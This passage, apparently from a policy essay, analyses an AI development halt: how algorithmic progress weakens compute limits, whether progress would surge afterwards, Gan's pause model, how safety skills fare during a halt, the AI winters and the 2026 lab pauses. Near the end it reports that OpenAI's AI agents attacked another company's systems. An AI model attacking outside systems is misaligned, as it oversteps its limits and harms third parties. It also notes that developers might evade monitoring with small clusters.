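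Even that might not be slow enough, because MIRI's draft lets owners replace chips that wear out. If they did, the stock of chips would stay constant, and any algorithmic progress would increase effective capacity. Existing models could also improve somewhat without further training, since some give better answers when they run for longer on each question.

Algorithmic progress would also weaken the limit on training. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 operations to train today, a hundred times the level at which the draft bans training. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the requirement would fall below that level in just over four years. If it grew 1.2-fold a year, this would take about 25 years, and if it grew 60-fold, just over one year. Regulators could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett therefore thinks governments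 would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

In the cost model, this progress reduces R, the cost of rebuilding everything. In the earlier example with 30 per cent shared use, the cost of reversal reaches $6.7 billion after thirty years if R stays at $10 billion. If better methods cut R by 9 per cent a year, the cost peaks at about $1.8 billion after seven years and then falls to $0.4 billion by year thirty. In that case, the cost would never be too high for a government that valued the technology at $5 billion. Real costs would fall less evenly, because better algorithms don't make it cheaper to build a power station or staff a regulator.

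### Whether progress would jump after a halt

Some opponents of a halt fear that an overhang would make AI advance dangerously fast afterwards. AI Impacts argues that this could happen only if the limits either end suddenly or are evaded, and if developers can catch up with where they would have been without the halt.

A halt could plausibly end suddenly if a law expired, a court struck it down, or a government panicked about a rival. To avoid this, AI Impacts suggests raising a limit on training gradually. Evasion is also plausible. If Barnett is right about falling requirements, a developer might eventually train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor.

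Full catch-up is less likely. AI Impacts expects developers to recover some of the lost ground, but not to return quickly to where they would have been without the halt. If they recovered none of it and simply resumed at their old pace, a five-year halt would delay everything by five years. A halt would interrupt what developers learn from each training run, as well as the money, talented staff and useful data that successful models bring in. AI tools also speed up research, but developers could regain that advantage almost immediately by using stored models.

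Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that pauses while its computing power keeps growing. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. After a year's pause, the company therefore has four times as much computing power and does research twice as fast. The development Gan models takes 18 months without a pause, and Gan's equations imply that a 12-month pause at the start delays completion by only about five months.

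In Gan's model, this catch-up can make AI development safer. Some of the danger builds up over the time the company spends operating a powerful model. The rest comes from each advance in capability, however quickly the company makes it. A pause at the start adds little danger because the first model is relatively weak, and the catch-up then shortens the time spent operating more dangerous ones. Even if safety research achieves nothing, this pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 per cent. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability, because the company spends the pause operating a much more dangerous model.

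These percentages are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The result also assumes that a faster advance is no more dangerous than a slow one. If it is more dangerous, catching up could make a pause harmful. Gan reports that a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on when to build superintelligence also lists an overhang of computing power among the ways a pause can backfire.

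The model is a poor guide to a halt lasting decades. Its equations imply that after a ten-year pause, the company would finish development about a day after resuming, because the company's computing power would have grown a millionfold. Computing power could not grow that much if governments capped chip production, as MIRI's draft would let them do. Under such a cap, any overhang would have to come mostly from better algorithms, which the research limits are meant to prevent.

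Other technologies offer little evidence of overhang. AI Impacts doubts that a good historical comparison exists, because it would need something like computing power that had grown steadily until an outside event stopped it. Land speed records have shown some catch-up, but it didn't last, and few people work on them. The American navy grew enormously after the naval treaties lapsed, but the Second World War is enough to explain the growth. British battleship building restarted slowly. Aircraft kept improving throughout the battleship holiday because the treaties did not limit them, and this made the aircraft carriers of the 1940s better. An overhang therefore seems most likely where people can keep improving a key ingredient during the ban.

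### What would happen to safety research

A halt could also erode the skills needed to make AI safe. Researchers would have only older or smaller models to study, and what they learned might not apply to more powerful ones. AI Impacts argues that time for safety work is most valuable when developers are close to building dangerous models, because by then they know more about what those models will be like.

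Gan tests a version of this objection by assuming that half of all safety knowledge becomes useless as AI advances through the 18 months, while safety research becomes three times as productive. Under these assumptions, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves from the start of that period to about month nine. Waiting until then cuts the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing immediately. Pausing too early therefore does fairly little harm in this example, although the harm could be greater over decades.

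Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint because safety research takes time. But he argues that an indefinite shutdown of nearly all AI development may not leave room for that research, including work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend).

MIRI's researchers would still let people study existing models and train new ones below the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they aren't confident it would be enough. They also doubt that companies can solve alignment quickly by having AI do the research, because early systems may not be capable or trustworthy enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) would continue a halt until researchers had good reason to believe development could resume safely,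 which might take decades.

This is a good reply to the claim that a halt would waste time, since slow research is better than none. It is less convincing about skills, because safety researchers who spent twenty years on old models might understand them very well and still be unprepared for new ones.

If safety research declined, the halt might last longer. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions only after the alignment field has had years of success in solving problems. A field that had lost its funding and experts could not meet that condition. Lost expertise would then help prolong the halt, but it would be expertise in making AI safe rather than in building it. A government that wanted advanced AI badly enough could still drop the condition.

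Funding safety research during a halt would also preserve many of the skills needed to build more powerful models, because safety researchers train, modify and test models. Japan's research whaling similarly kept its crews in practice.

### The AI winters and the pauses of 2026

AI research has lost much of its funding twice, in periods known as AI winters. Britain cut most of its support for the field after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and American defence funding fell during the 1970s. In the late 1980s companies lost interest in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The market for Lisp machines, computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed at about the same time.

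The ideas survived better than the machines. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method of training neural networks, which are the basis of today's AI. Three years later Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to read handwritten digits. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest with a larger network of a similar kind, trained on two graphics cards made for video games. It had taken more than twenty years to get enough data and computing power for the method, and the gaming industry had paid for much of the improvement in chips. This is probably the closest AI has come to an overhang.

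The AI winters are weak evidence about a ban. Research remained legal, and a few groups continued to train students. The skills they preserved were also those of small teams with modest computers. Lisp machines did disappear, but few customers wanted them back because ordinary computers had become good enough to replace them.

The pauses of 2026 were much shorter. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its AI agents attacked another company's systems. It delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August and began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It published that account on 31 August and released a new model the next day. In September, OpenAI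 paused training again and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

The summer pauses show that a company can return to work quickly when it has kept its staff and chips. Both companies did so, and much of their other work continued. Employees had good reason to expect training to resume, so few had cause to change careers. Even at the rate Benkard estimated for aircraft workers, AI teams would lose only about 2 per cent of their experience in a two-week pause. So small a loss would probably go unnoticed, and it would be almost no evidence of how much expertise would remain after the experienced people had retired.
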